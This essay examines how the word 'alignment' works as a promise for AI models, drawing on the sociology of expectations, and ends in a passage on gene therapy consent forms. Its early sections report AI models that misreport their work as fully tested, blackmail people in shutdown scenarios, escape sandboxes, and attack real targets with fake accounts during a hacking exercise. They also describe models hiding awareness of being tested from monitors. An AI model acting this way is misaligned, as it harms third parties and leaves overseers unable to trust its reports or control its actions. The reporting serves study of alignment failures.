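Models now carry out instructions that would have been far beyond InstructGPT. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. It still occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research task it pursued poorly chosen measures of success.

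A model that understands a task but ignores the limits on how to do it is more worrying than one that misreads an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a document published with the models about their tests, abilities and risks, describes some behavior of this kind, including reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it registered these actions as transgressive while taking them. The examples from Anthropic's own offices are more mundane. In one, Claude reported a software release as healthy without enough checking, and in another, it claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not.

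These are failures to do what the user wanted, and a rater could easily miss them. A rater comparing two reports without time to run the software may well prefer the one that describes everything as working.

### The incidents of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". AISI (2026) used this definition when it investigated an incident in its own tests in July.

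AISI was testing models' hacking skills by having them retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that accompany public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

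Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of the exercise across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

One reasonable defence of the model is that the exercise called for hacking, and that a model which mistakes everyone it meets for part of the simulation is not necessarily willing to hurt anyone. AISI accepted that its own choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this defence in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 again frequently wrote that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking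 so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

In the replays, Mythos 5 was right that the targets were simulated, because the researchers could not ethically test the claim any other way. But its stated reasons were bad and its behaviour did not change when the instructions contradicted them, both of which count against the model. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but weaker results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

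OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the disclosure prompted the company to review its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In all four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

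*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's much wider follow-up search, which scanned about 481 million transcripts and sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. It found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about how often such incidents happen at Anthropic, but four in 481 million is misleadingly low as a failure rate, because the search was deliberately broad and a great many of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to reach a stranger's computer. AISI's nine in 43 is misleadingly high, because it comes from a single exercise with the filters off.

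*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the July incidents, including AISI's, to poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic noted that it had described both issues in earlier system cards. Anyone who had read those cards closely would have known that a model called "aligned" could still behave this way.

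### From 39% to 3.1%

Newer models do much better on some of the same problems. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program, and recorded how often the models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released five months later, in 3.1%.

That is a large improvement in a short time, and most of it came before Mythos 5.2, since Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%. The cause is harder to establish, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same doubt applies to the replays of AISI's exercise, where newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push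 Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about whether better training or greater awareness of evaluation explains the change. Both could contribute, and a lower score alone can't distinguish between them.

### Which training carries over?

Anthropic's blackmail test shows more clearly what training can and can't do. The test places a model in a fictional workplace, where it reads that someone plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about that person. Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, blackmailed the person up to 96% of the time. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of how it changed its training.

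*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of their training in being helpful, honest and harmless used "standard chat-based RLHF data", with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. This had been enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but not once they gave it tools and left it to work.

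Kutasov and colleagues think that in these unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories often go, with an AI that turns on people. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is some of the best direct evidence on the limits of preference fine-tuning, which shaped behaviour in conversations, where the training comparisons came from, and much less elsewhere.

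Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose the unethical option in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
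| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The 15% is surprisingly high because all of the roughly 10,000 training examples showed an AI declining almost the same temptation that the test presents. The model learned little from them. Training on answers that explained why the unethical option was wrong worked far better, even though the final choice was the same.

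Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the examples with the preference model, or reward model, from Anthropic's RLHF, but this worked even worse than the filter behind the 15% result. They believe the preference model was a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in such situations. That fits the warning by Rafailov and colleagues that a reward model is accurate only for the kind of text it was trained on.

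The most encouraging result came from the advice data, in which the user faces a dilemma and Claude only talks it through. The user might, for example, have a reasonable goal that would be easier to reach by getting round some form of oversight. These conversations are quite unlike a test in which Claude itself holds the compromising emails, yet training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without the rewriting, the rate went back up to 19%.

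Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, also helped. In one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target the test. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The results for two models that Anthropic released are less encouraging. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 partly on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than later models such as Opus 4.5. Anthropic's run of perfect scores begins with Haiku 4.5. A perfect score is much weaker evidence when the model was trained on similar questions, but that difference is missing from the headline. Kutasov and colleagues themselves call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it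 much in general.

Most of the remedies that worked had the model imitate written answers or read documents. These methods are not preference fine-tuning, because nobody had to choose between two responses. Kutasov and colleagues add that they do not replace good reinforcement learning. Even so, some of the improvement in "alignment" since 2025 came from techniques other than preference fine-tuning, which made the word familiar.

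Seven months later Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the advice experiment, since Kutasov and colleagues found some training that carries over well after many attempts that did not, and Lindsey describes what usually happens.

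The distinction between better test scores and better behavior in other situations matters more as companies automate the work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working by itself, improved models' scores on public tests for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, including privacy violations, without making the models less capable. Anthropic also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", since the tests count common failures. After Sonnet 4.5, a better score on the target test is a reason to check how the model behaves in other situations.

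### Whose values would a test measure?

There is no agreed test for alignment with human values. Companies measure something narrower, which is how closely a model follows their own documents. In its June card, Anthropic states that the goal of post-training is an assistant whose behaviour "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution", and the company has a set of evaluations for this. A model could score perfectly on them and still offend many people who disagree with the constitution.

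A model's behavior in familiar cases also doesn't show what it has learned from a document it follows. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of their values, after pretraining but before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described, because the fine-tuning examples were compatible with both sets of values. A model that declines to invent doctors' recommendations for a herbal tea might have learned to care about buyers, or only to avoid legal trouble for sellers. These two motives would lead to different responses if someone asked for a lie that was legal.

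Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in models trained on the constitution, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. The gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. This suggests that a model can learn a description of good values without fully applying it to itself, though a model's reports about its own beliefs are limited evidence.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from an essay written for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want, evhub thought it a close call but would probably pick Claude. This is an unusually strong endorsement of a model's values, but it is one person's judgement about a hypothetical and could not support a product page's claim that a model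 shares humanity's values.

### Dangerous goals

evhub was much more worried about future systems, as the essay's title suggests. Kutasov and colleagues also end their mostly cheerful report by stating that aligning superintelligent AI "is still an unsolved problem". They add that Anthropic's auditing could not rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. Its zero on the blackmail test, they write, is a result on the current tests and no guarantee of safety elsewhere.

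The 2026 incidents are not good evidence that models secretly want power either, and citing them as proof goes beyond what the investigators found. Mythos 5 attacked a software project while trying to complete the exercise that AISI had set, so it was using unacceptable means to reach an assigned goal rather than pursuing one of its own. That behavior is still dangerous, and would be more so in a more capable system with a worse assignment.

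Evidence on this question is also becoming harder to collect. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved. Researchers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes out before acting, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always write down its awareness of being evaluated. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team has turned to tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These tools can already detect some things a model leaves out of its written reasoning, as in the finding about transgressive actions, but researchers can't yet use them to certify that a model has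 no dangerous goals.

### "Best-aligned"

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Section 4a*, part of an independent online summary of the card, quotes Anthropic as calling the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". The card also describes the model as likely posing "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

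Anthropic based the praise on reports from staff who tried the model, signs of cheating during training, an automated audit of behaviour, tests by outsiders, and studies of honesty, destructive actions and adherence to the constitution. *Overview*, from the same summary, reports that destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. Resistance to misuse more than doubled. Attackers who hid instructions in material the model read succeeded about 20% of the time against earlier models and almost never against this one.

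The two statements are compatible because a model's risk depends on more than how often it misbehaves. Roughly,

expected harm = number of tasks × share of tasks that go wrong × average harm when one does

A fall from 25% to 0.8% divides the rate of destructive actions by about 31. If an older model did 1,000 jobs and took a destructive action in 250 of them, the newer model would reach the same 250 after 31,250 jobs, which is not many for a successful product. Greater ability also raises the damage each destructive action can do. A weak model that goes wrong might delete a folder, while one that is expert at finding security flaws could do far more damage, and people will trust it with more important systems.

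Mythos Preview's ability must have mattered more than its number of users, because Anthropic published the card without putting the model on general sale. With Fable 5 in June, wide use became part of the explanation. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low but noted that general release had opened new pathways to harm.

A developer's newest model is also not necessarily its best-aligned. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic still called Mythos Preview "best-aligned" and described Opus 4.8 as having a similar profile. Mythos 5 then came out slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, despite being more capable. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low", based on an automated assessment that counts deception and cooperation with misuse, among other things. In the system card, it also stated that the model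 showed more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. Anthropic chose the tests for that comparison, as any company does in its own system card.

Seven weeks later, the same model created fake accounts to pressure a stranger. It also left the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. "Low" was probably a fair summary of the June audit, but a reader could not have predicted from it how the model would behave in a hacking exercise with internet access.

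Anthropic publicly raised its rating of alignment risk between June and September. The summary of the June card originally rated the risk as "low", but on 25 June the company corrected this to "very low" to match the detailed chapter. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

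These ratings rest on judgement as much as on data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the November card and complained that Anthropic's risk categories are still "a function of vibes", and that the company gathers many measurements and then decides how it feels about them. Mowshowitz thought most of the resulting decisions were good, and tentatively agreed with the decision to keep the alignment risk of Mythos 5.2 at "low" even though the model's rate in the sandbox test was less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's.

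## How can a name work as a promise?

The gap between the word "aligned" and the evidence matters only if somebody relies on the word. A customer who takes it to mean "pleasant to talk to" will probably get what they expected. The sociology of expectations, a field that took shape in the 1990s, offers an account of how people come to rely on such words for more than that. Its researchers study how statements about a technology's future change what people do now.

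Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the approach as looking at the future instead of into it. A sociologist of expectations studies who predicts that surgeons will one day transplant pig hearts into people, who believes the prediction, and what the believers then fund or build, while a forecaster asks whether the transplants will happen.

Suppose a start-up announces that its new battery will power lorries within five years. Because of the announcement, engineers join the company, a bank lends it money for a factory, and a rival drops its own design. The battery is now more likely to reach the market, although its chemistry has not changed. Sociologists call such a statement "performative" because it helps bring about the situation it describes. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, add that promises can make a new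 technology look like a necessity and coordinate many people who have never met.

Not everyone involved has to believe the promise. Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020), in *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, distinguish what a person expects from what that person thinks everyone else expects. Their example is aid workers who consider their organisation's spending on machine learning a waste but admit that most colleagues expect a great deal from it. Someone in that position might still put machine learning in the next grant application.

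### From promise to requirement

Harro van Lente developed the best-known idea in the field, partly with Arie Rip. In *Promising technology* (1993), he claims that promises turn into requirements. First, other people accept a promise, or at least give it a chance. The promise then becomes an agenda, as funders, researchers and companies take on the work it implies. Eventually those who accepted money or support because of the promise have to show results.

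Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, explains why this can go on for years. An accepted promise protects a project for a while, so its makers can work without proving themselves every month. The result they eventually have to produce can be far from what they promised, as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round.

Brown and Michael's main case, the transplanting of animal organs into people, shows how an old expectation can keep setting the agenda, including who sits on a committee. In the early 1990s genetic engineering had revived hopes of using whole pig organs, and one leading UK company foresaw clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator later told Brown and Michael that the official committee on the subject had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because it was supposed to deal with whole organs. By then some researchers were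 more interested in transplanting cells into the brain.

The history of "alignment" can be arranged in the same order, though this does not show that the name caused any of the events. In 2022 OpenAI announced that RLHF had made its models "more aligned". By 2025 several major developers were defining alignment in much the same way, which looks like a shared agenda. In 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's hacking exercise, which looks like a requirement, but Anthropic would surely have had to explain that conduct whatever it called its training.

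If the sequence does apply, it may have some benefit, because a name taken from a goal gives critics a standard to hold the company to. Critics can embarrass a company that calls its model "aligned" by pointing out that the model attacked a software project, but the attack hardly contradicts a claim that the company fine-tuned the model on raters' preferences.

But the last step often fails. Audétat describes technologies that kept their funding and credibility without the promised breakthroughs, as if their makers could put off delivery forever, and others that produced results but did not interest investors. Pesch (2019) writes in *Democracy versus innovation* that people who made a failed promise tend to blame too little money, too much legislation or an unready society, while nobody examines the promisers' own credibility.

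Even an accepted promise may not lead to investment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery. Vague promises influenced policymakers but made companies hesitate and wait for one another, because nobody had specified what customers would eventually want. "Aligned with human values" is a very open-ended promise, so by the same reasoning it might persuade policymakers more than companies deciding what to buy.

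### Who is most certain?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people most certain about a piece of knowledge are those who use it but did not produce it. The people who produce it are often unsure of it because they have seen how messy the experiments were. Outsiders and competitors, who are further from the work than the users, are also unsure, sometimes for moral or political reasons. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough", meaning a low point in uncertainty, and Brown and Michael use it to interpret their interviews.

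A scientist can move along this curve, and may be cautious in the laboratory but confident in front of investors. Brown and Michael think this need not feel like a contradiction to the scientist. They are more concerned that entrepreneurs can profit at once from a rising share price, whereas investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the losses if the technology fails years later.

The UK government announced its first COVID-19 contact-tracing app on 12 April 2020, released it for trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May, and stopped the trial in June. Samuel and Sims (2021), in *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app as both an emerging technology*, classed 48% of 234 national newspaper articles as supportive and 19% as critical. In the island's own newspaper, 95% were supportive. Most of the eight people they interviewed from the app's development and oversight were much more cautious.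 One pointed out that the app measured distance by Bluetooth, which was not designed for that purpose.

This fits MacKenzie's pattern, but the timing of the interviews makes the evidence weaker. Samuel and Sims interviewed the insiders between June and August, when the trial was failing or had already stopped, and people often remember having had doubts once something has gone wrong. Brown and Michael's interviews about pig organs have the same weakness, and one of the surgeons they interviewed admitted that it is easy to be wise after the event.

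InstructGPT's launch only partly fits the theory that people closer to the work are more cautious about it. Ouyang and colleagues, who had done the training, were more cautious than Fortune's report on it. But one of the most confident assessments came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who was also close to the work. Perhaps he was speaking as an entrepreneur that day, but a theory that can reclassify a scientist who doesn't fit it deserves caution.

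### Modest promises

Cautious statements can also win support. In *Sociology of Low Expectations*, Gardner, Samuel and Williams (2015) studied a team at a UK children's hospital that offered deep brain stimulation, which treats severe movement disorders by sending electrical pulses to the brain from an implanted device. Families had often seen videos of dramatic recoveries, and some hoped their child would walk or talk. The clinicians steered them towards smaller and less certain goals.

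Gardner and colleagues call this "recalibration" and argue that it helped keep the treatment going. Families and clinicians agreed in advance on what would count as success, so that a small improvement would not look like a failure. The clinicians also regarded honesty about the limits as a moral duty, a view that can be sincere even though recalibration was useful.

Caution and optimism often come from the same people. Gardner and colleagues cite research by Richard Tutton on US biotechnology companies, which may publish optimistic forecasts only if they also list what could go wrong. The list protects them if they are later accused of misleading investors. For *Beyond the hype* (2023), De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues interviewed 30 scientists, clinicians and others working on AI and robotics for health care. The interviewees generally warned against hype, but some acknowledged that it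 brought money into their field and helped their careers.

In 2022, OpenAI admitted that its models were "far from fully aligned." This was a plain warning, but it may also have made "more aligned" easier to believe, since a company that lists its product's faults sounds trustworthy. It also invited readers to judge the model against GPT-3 instead of against human values. We can't tell from the announcement alone whether the admission did more to warn readers or to reassure them, because that depends on what they believed after reading it.

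### Hype, disappointment and a doubtful curve

Nearly all of Brown and Michael's interviewees told the same story about pig organs, in which high hopes gave way to disappointment. Researchers had thought the rest would be easy once they overcame the first violent immune reaction, but then they met other immune barriers. Brown and Michael call such memories of past expectations "retrospecting prospects", and they call using those memories to argue about what will happen now "prospecting retrospects".

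The interviewees agreed about the history but disagreed about what it meant for stem cells. A kidney surgeon expected stem cells to meet fewer obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do". A researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, thought stem cells would run into the "same brick walls". Only a few people were interviewed, but their disagreement is a useful caution for anyone who reasons from an earlier technology to AI. People can accept the history and still claim, sometimes correctly, that their own case is different.

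The consultancy Gartner has turned the story into a chart called the hype cycle, in which expectations climb to a peak, crash, and then recover to a realistic level. Dandurand and colleagues consider a rise and fall typical of some technologies, but they add in a footnote that Gartner's model is full of inconsistencies and ambiguities. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists other researchers' complaints that the curve is inaccurate, too simple and liable to mislead people who use it to make decisions. Audétat sees Gartner as a participant in the market for technological promises that its chart is supposed to describe.

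Brown and Michael point out that any model of this kind is circular if high hopes are what mark a technology as early-stage, since early-stage technologies will then attract high hopes by definition. The stages also do not follow a fixed order. Audétat notes that hype sometimes rebounds and that many disappointing fields quietly drop out of the news. Enthusiasm for "alignment" in 2022 therefore gave no grounds for predicting a crash by a certain date.

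### What a name adds

Most of this research concerns predictions and plans, which people usually express in whole sentences. "We will begin clinical trials in 1996" has a subject, an action and a date, so anyone can check it in 1997. "Aligned model" has no date and does not specify what the model is aligned with. It also sounds like a description of something already done, so other people can repeat it without noticing that they are making a claim, as a journalist does by writing "better-aligned text".

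De Togni and colleagues cite the sociologist Adam Hedgecoe's argument that a field's choice of terms can help it attract funding and support. In *Will the bubble burst?*, Michalec (2025) borrows a definition of a buzzword as a term that draws its power from "ambiguous meaning and strong normative resonance". Kirk and colleagues make a similar point when they compare "alignment" to an empty signifier.

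Michalec also observes that renaming a technology helps innovators escape old criticisms and start a new round of promotion. In Michalec's experience, "smart cities", "connected cities" and "digital twins" for planning were similar ideas about using sensors and digital maps in towns. This is a reason to be wary of replacing "alignment" with a new term, since critics would have to make their case again.

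Meat grown from animal cells has changed names too. Stephens, King and Lyall (2018), in *Blood, meat, and upscaling tissue engineering*, report that most scientists in the field at first preferred "in vitro meat". The preferred term became "cultured meat" around the time of a 2013 press conference where tasters ate the first laboratory-grown burger. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the technology, later introduced "clean meat". The names shifted from describing the method towards praising the product. We can't tell from the change of names alone whether it affected what shoppers or investors thought.

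### Studies of AI companies' promises

Two recent works apply these ideas to general AI, meaning systems that could do any intellectual task a person can. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays from autumn 2024 by the chief executives of AI companies, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each author distances himself from hype before making enormous predictions, presents general AI as the next stage of history, mentions risks without letting them alter his conclusion, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable without advertising them.

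The third of these moves affects how to read a company's caveats. Barkett's test for whether a caveat is more than decoration is whether it narrows the claims that follow. The test is good, although Barkett applies it rather severely. Amodei discusses five things that would slow progress, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, which seems to be at least an attempt to narrow his claims. Barkett thinks this discussion mainly makes the optimistic numbers look calculated.

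Belsunces Gonçalves examines a wider set of statements by leading figures in general AI and proposes the term "deep hype". Unlike ordinary hype, which concerns a product that people will soon be able to try, deep hype concerns a transformation of civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check it now. The paper finds nine kinds of uncertainty that keep such a promise open, including what general AI is, when it will arrive, how it will make money and who will govern it. It treats general AI as infeasible and almost entirely speculative, a judgement that has become hard to defend as models have taken on more and more skilled work. The point that such promises cannot be checked now holds either way, and it also applies to the hope that today's training will keep far more capable systems free of dangerous goals.

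Neither work discusses "alignment" as a name for training or measures what audiences believe. Barkett describes the study as an account of how companies produce these visions and leaves their reception to other research. Both works are therefore evidence that AI companies make large promises about the future, but they offer only suggestive evidence about the effect of a single word.

### A test in four steps

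To show that the name "alignment" works as a promise, one would have to establish four things about the same audience:

1. The audience takes the name up.
2. It comes to believe more than the evidence supports.
3. It acts on that belief.
4. The name made the difference, and not the product's performance, the company's brand or its track record.

A head teacher choosing a chatbot for pupils might read in a brochure that one model is "aligned with human values" and repeat the phrase to the governors. The head concludes that the model will never give a child dangerous advice, and so decides not to pay for monitoring. The name worked as a promise only if the head would have paid for monitoring had the brochure described the model as "fine-tuned on raters' preferences". If the head skipped monitoring because a neighbouring school had used the chatbot for a year without trouble, the name did not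 affect the decision.

The second step is to compare people's beliefs with the evidence on current models. People believe too much if they think developers have shown that a model shares human values or lacks dangerous goals. High trust in an "aligned" model may therefore be justified, depending on what the person trusts it to do.

The fourth step is the hardest, because companies rarely change a name while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter can do this by giving two groups descriptions that differ only in the label. Outside an experiment, researchers have to use weaker comparisons, such as the same buyer's decisions before and after a change of wording, or two companies that describe similar products in different terms. Buyers' stated reasons help somewhat, but people often give a respectable reason for a decision they made on price.

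| Step | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking up the name | People outside the companies use "aligned" when they describe or choose models | They don't notice the word, or use it only when quoting a company |
| Believing too much | They think training has secured human values or ruled out dangerous goals | They take it to mean "follows instructions" or "polite" |
| Acting on it | They drop a check, pay more or relax a rule because of the belief | They hold the belief but decide as they would have anyway |
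| The name made the difference | The effect shrinks when a neutral name replaces "alignment" | The effect stays the same under any name |

### Can the theory lose?

A sceptic could complain that the sociology of expectations can explain any outcome. A company's boast counts as a promise, and its modesty as a use of low expectations. Success counts as proof that the promise was performative, failure as the familiar disappointment, and the absence of any result as the makers postponing delivery. Belsunces Gonçalves even argues that warnings of extinction feed hype, as predictions of abundance do.

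This is a fair complaint about careless uses of the theory, but some researchers in and around the field make a narrower claim. Stephens and colleagues draw on studies of financial markets in which only a few economic models brought about the markets they described. Some models had no effect on what people did, and others made markets less like their predictions. If promises can also have no effect or the opposite effect, someone has to find out which occurred.

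The table's right-hand column lists the results that would count against the theory for "alignment". The clearest would be a well-run experiment in which people expect exactly the same of a model whether its maker calls it "aligned" or "fine-tuned on raters' preferences". Evidence that investment followed sales and abilities, with no sign that the word mattered, would also count against the theory. Company caveats must also be judged by their effect on expectations. They count as recruiting support only if readers expect more after reading them, and as warnings if readers expect less.

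The name could also put people off. Wang and Göksel's essay *AI Alignment Is Censorship* treats "alignment" as a label for chatbots that refuse requests. If many people reacted that way, the word would change their expectations but would not work as a promise, because it would make them want the product less.

Each of the four steps must also lead to the next. Showing that journalists repeat the word, that the public overestimates AI safety and that investors spend a great deal of money would not establish this, because the investors may never have shared the public's belief. One legitimate way to link different groups follows from Dandurand and colleagues' distinction between personal and shared expectations. An investor who doubts that a model is safe may still buy shares because they expect the public to believe that it is. To claim that an investor acted on the name's supposed effect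 on other people, one would need evidence that this was their reasoning.

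## What happened to earlier technologies named after their goals?

Researchers were using the names "gene therapy", "personalised medicine" and "artificial intelligence" before anyone had achieved what the names describe. Enough time has passed in all three fields to see who relied on the name and whether the results arrived. In medicine, critics proposed more modest names, and some institutions adopted them. The last step in the test for a promissory name is to ask whether people would have acted differently under a neutral one. These name changes allow only a rough version of that step, because the evidence and the budgets were changing at the same time.

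### Gene therapy before it worked

Gene therapy means giving a person genetic material to treat a disease. Researchers often disable a virus, put a working gene inside it, and use this "vector" to carry the gene into the patient's cells. The first patients received gene-modified cells at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990.

Five years later the NIH was spending about $200 million a year on research related to gene therapy, and companies were probably spending more. NIH director Harold Varmus appointed a panel to judge the investment. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) counted 597 people who had undergone gene transfer, but found no study that had definitively shown a benefit to patients. The studies were small experiments designed to test whether a vector was safe and what the new gene did, and they lacked the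 control groups needed to show a benefit.

The panel nonetheless found a "mistaken and widespread perception" that gene therapy was more advanced than it was, and blamed "overselling" by researchers and their sponsors. Its members worried that people with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs while they waited for a cure, or that couples might count on a treatment that didn't exist when deciding whether to have children. The panel gave no count of people who had done either.

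The panel knew more about the NIH itself, because the institute directors had presented their programmes. Orkin and Motulsky told the directors to resist pressure to add gene therapy merely to "round out" their research. They also feared that enthusiasm for gene therapy was crowding out other uses of genetic discoveries. Statins, which lower cholesterol, came from research into how the body regulates cholesterol, and the panel thought researchers might not have made that discovery in the climate of 1995.

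People expected too much of gene therapy, and some funders seem to have acted on those expectations. It is much less clear that the name caused this. The panel called the field "gene therapy" throughout its report and asked researchers for restraint rather than a new name.

The number of possible customers also attracted investors, regardless of the field's name. In Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?*, Doris Zallen, a member of the NIH committee that reviewed the trials, said company money was already moving the field away from rare genetic disorders. Orkin and Motulsky expected such a shift but had not yet seen it, although most of the studies they reviewed already concerned cancer.

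### Research mistaken for treatment

A doctor treating a patient picks the dose that seems best for that person. In the first trial of a new product, researchers usually want to learn how much people can tolerate, so they give a low dose to a few participants, check for harm, and then give the next few a higher dose. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes a trial of this kind that the University of Pennsylvania began in 1997. It had six planned doses, and the highest, 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, was 300 times the lowest. Each group of three or four participants received a higher dose than the group before it, so a person's dose depended on their group and not on how ill they were.

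Bioethicists call the mistake of taking clinical research for ordinary care "therapeutic misconception." *Reducing therapeutic misconception* gives the example of participants who believe that researchers will adjust the treatment to each participant's needs. Someone with this belief may accept risks that they would refuse if they understood that the research was mainly meant to produce knowledge.

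*Consent Forms and the Therapeutic Misconception* (King, Henderson and colleagues, 2005) examined 321 consent forms from gene transfer studies submitted between 1990 and 2000. Almost all the studies were early trials in which participants had little chance of benefit.

| Wording in the consent form | Share of the 321 forms |
|---|---|
| "Patients" for the participants, in the study's title | 49% |
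| "Treat" for what the researchers would do | 39% |
| "Treatment" or "therapy" for the experimental product, in the title | 16% |
| A statement that direct benefit was unlikely | 14% |
| A consistent message that participants would not benefit | Less than 2% |

In one first-stage safety trial, the researchers told participants they hoped to "improve your symptoms and prolong your life with this treatment". Further on, under "Benefits", they wrote that nobody could predict whether a participant would benefit at all.

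King and colleagues also examined 68 of the forms word by word. They classed "gene transfer" as a research term and "gene therapy" as a mixed term, because it combines research and treatment. Every form used more than one term for the procedure, so a participant might have seen the same injection called "gene transfer", "the infusion", "gene therapy" and "treatment". This inconsistency did not change over the ten years.

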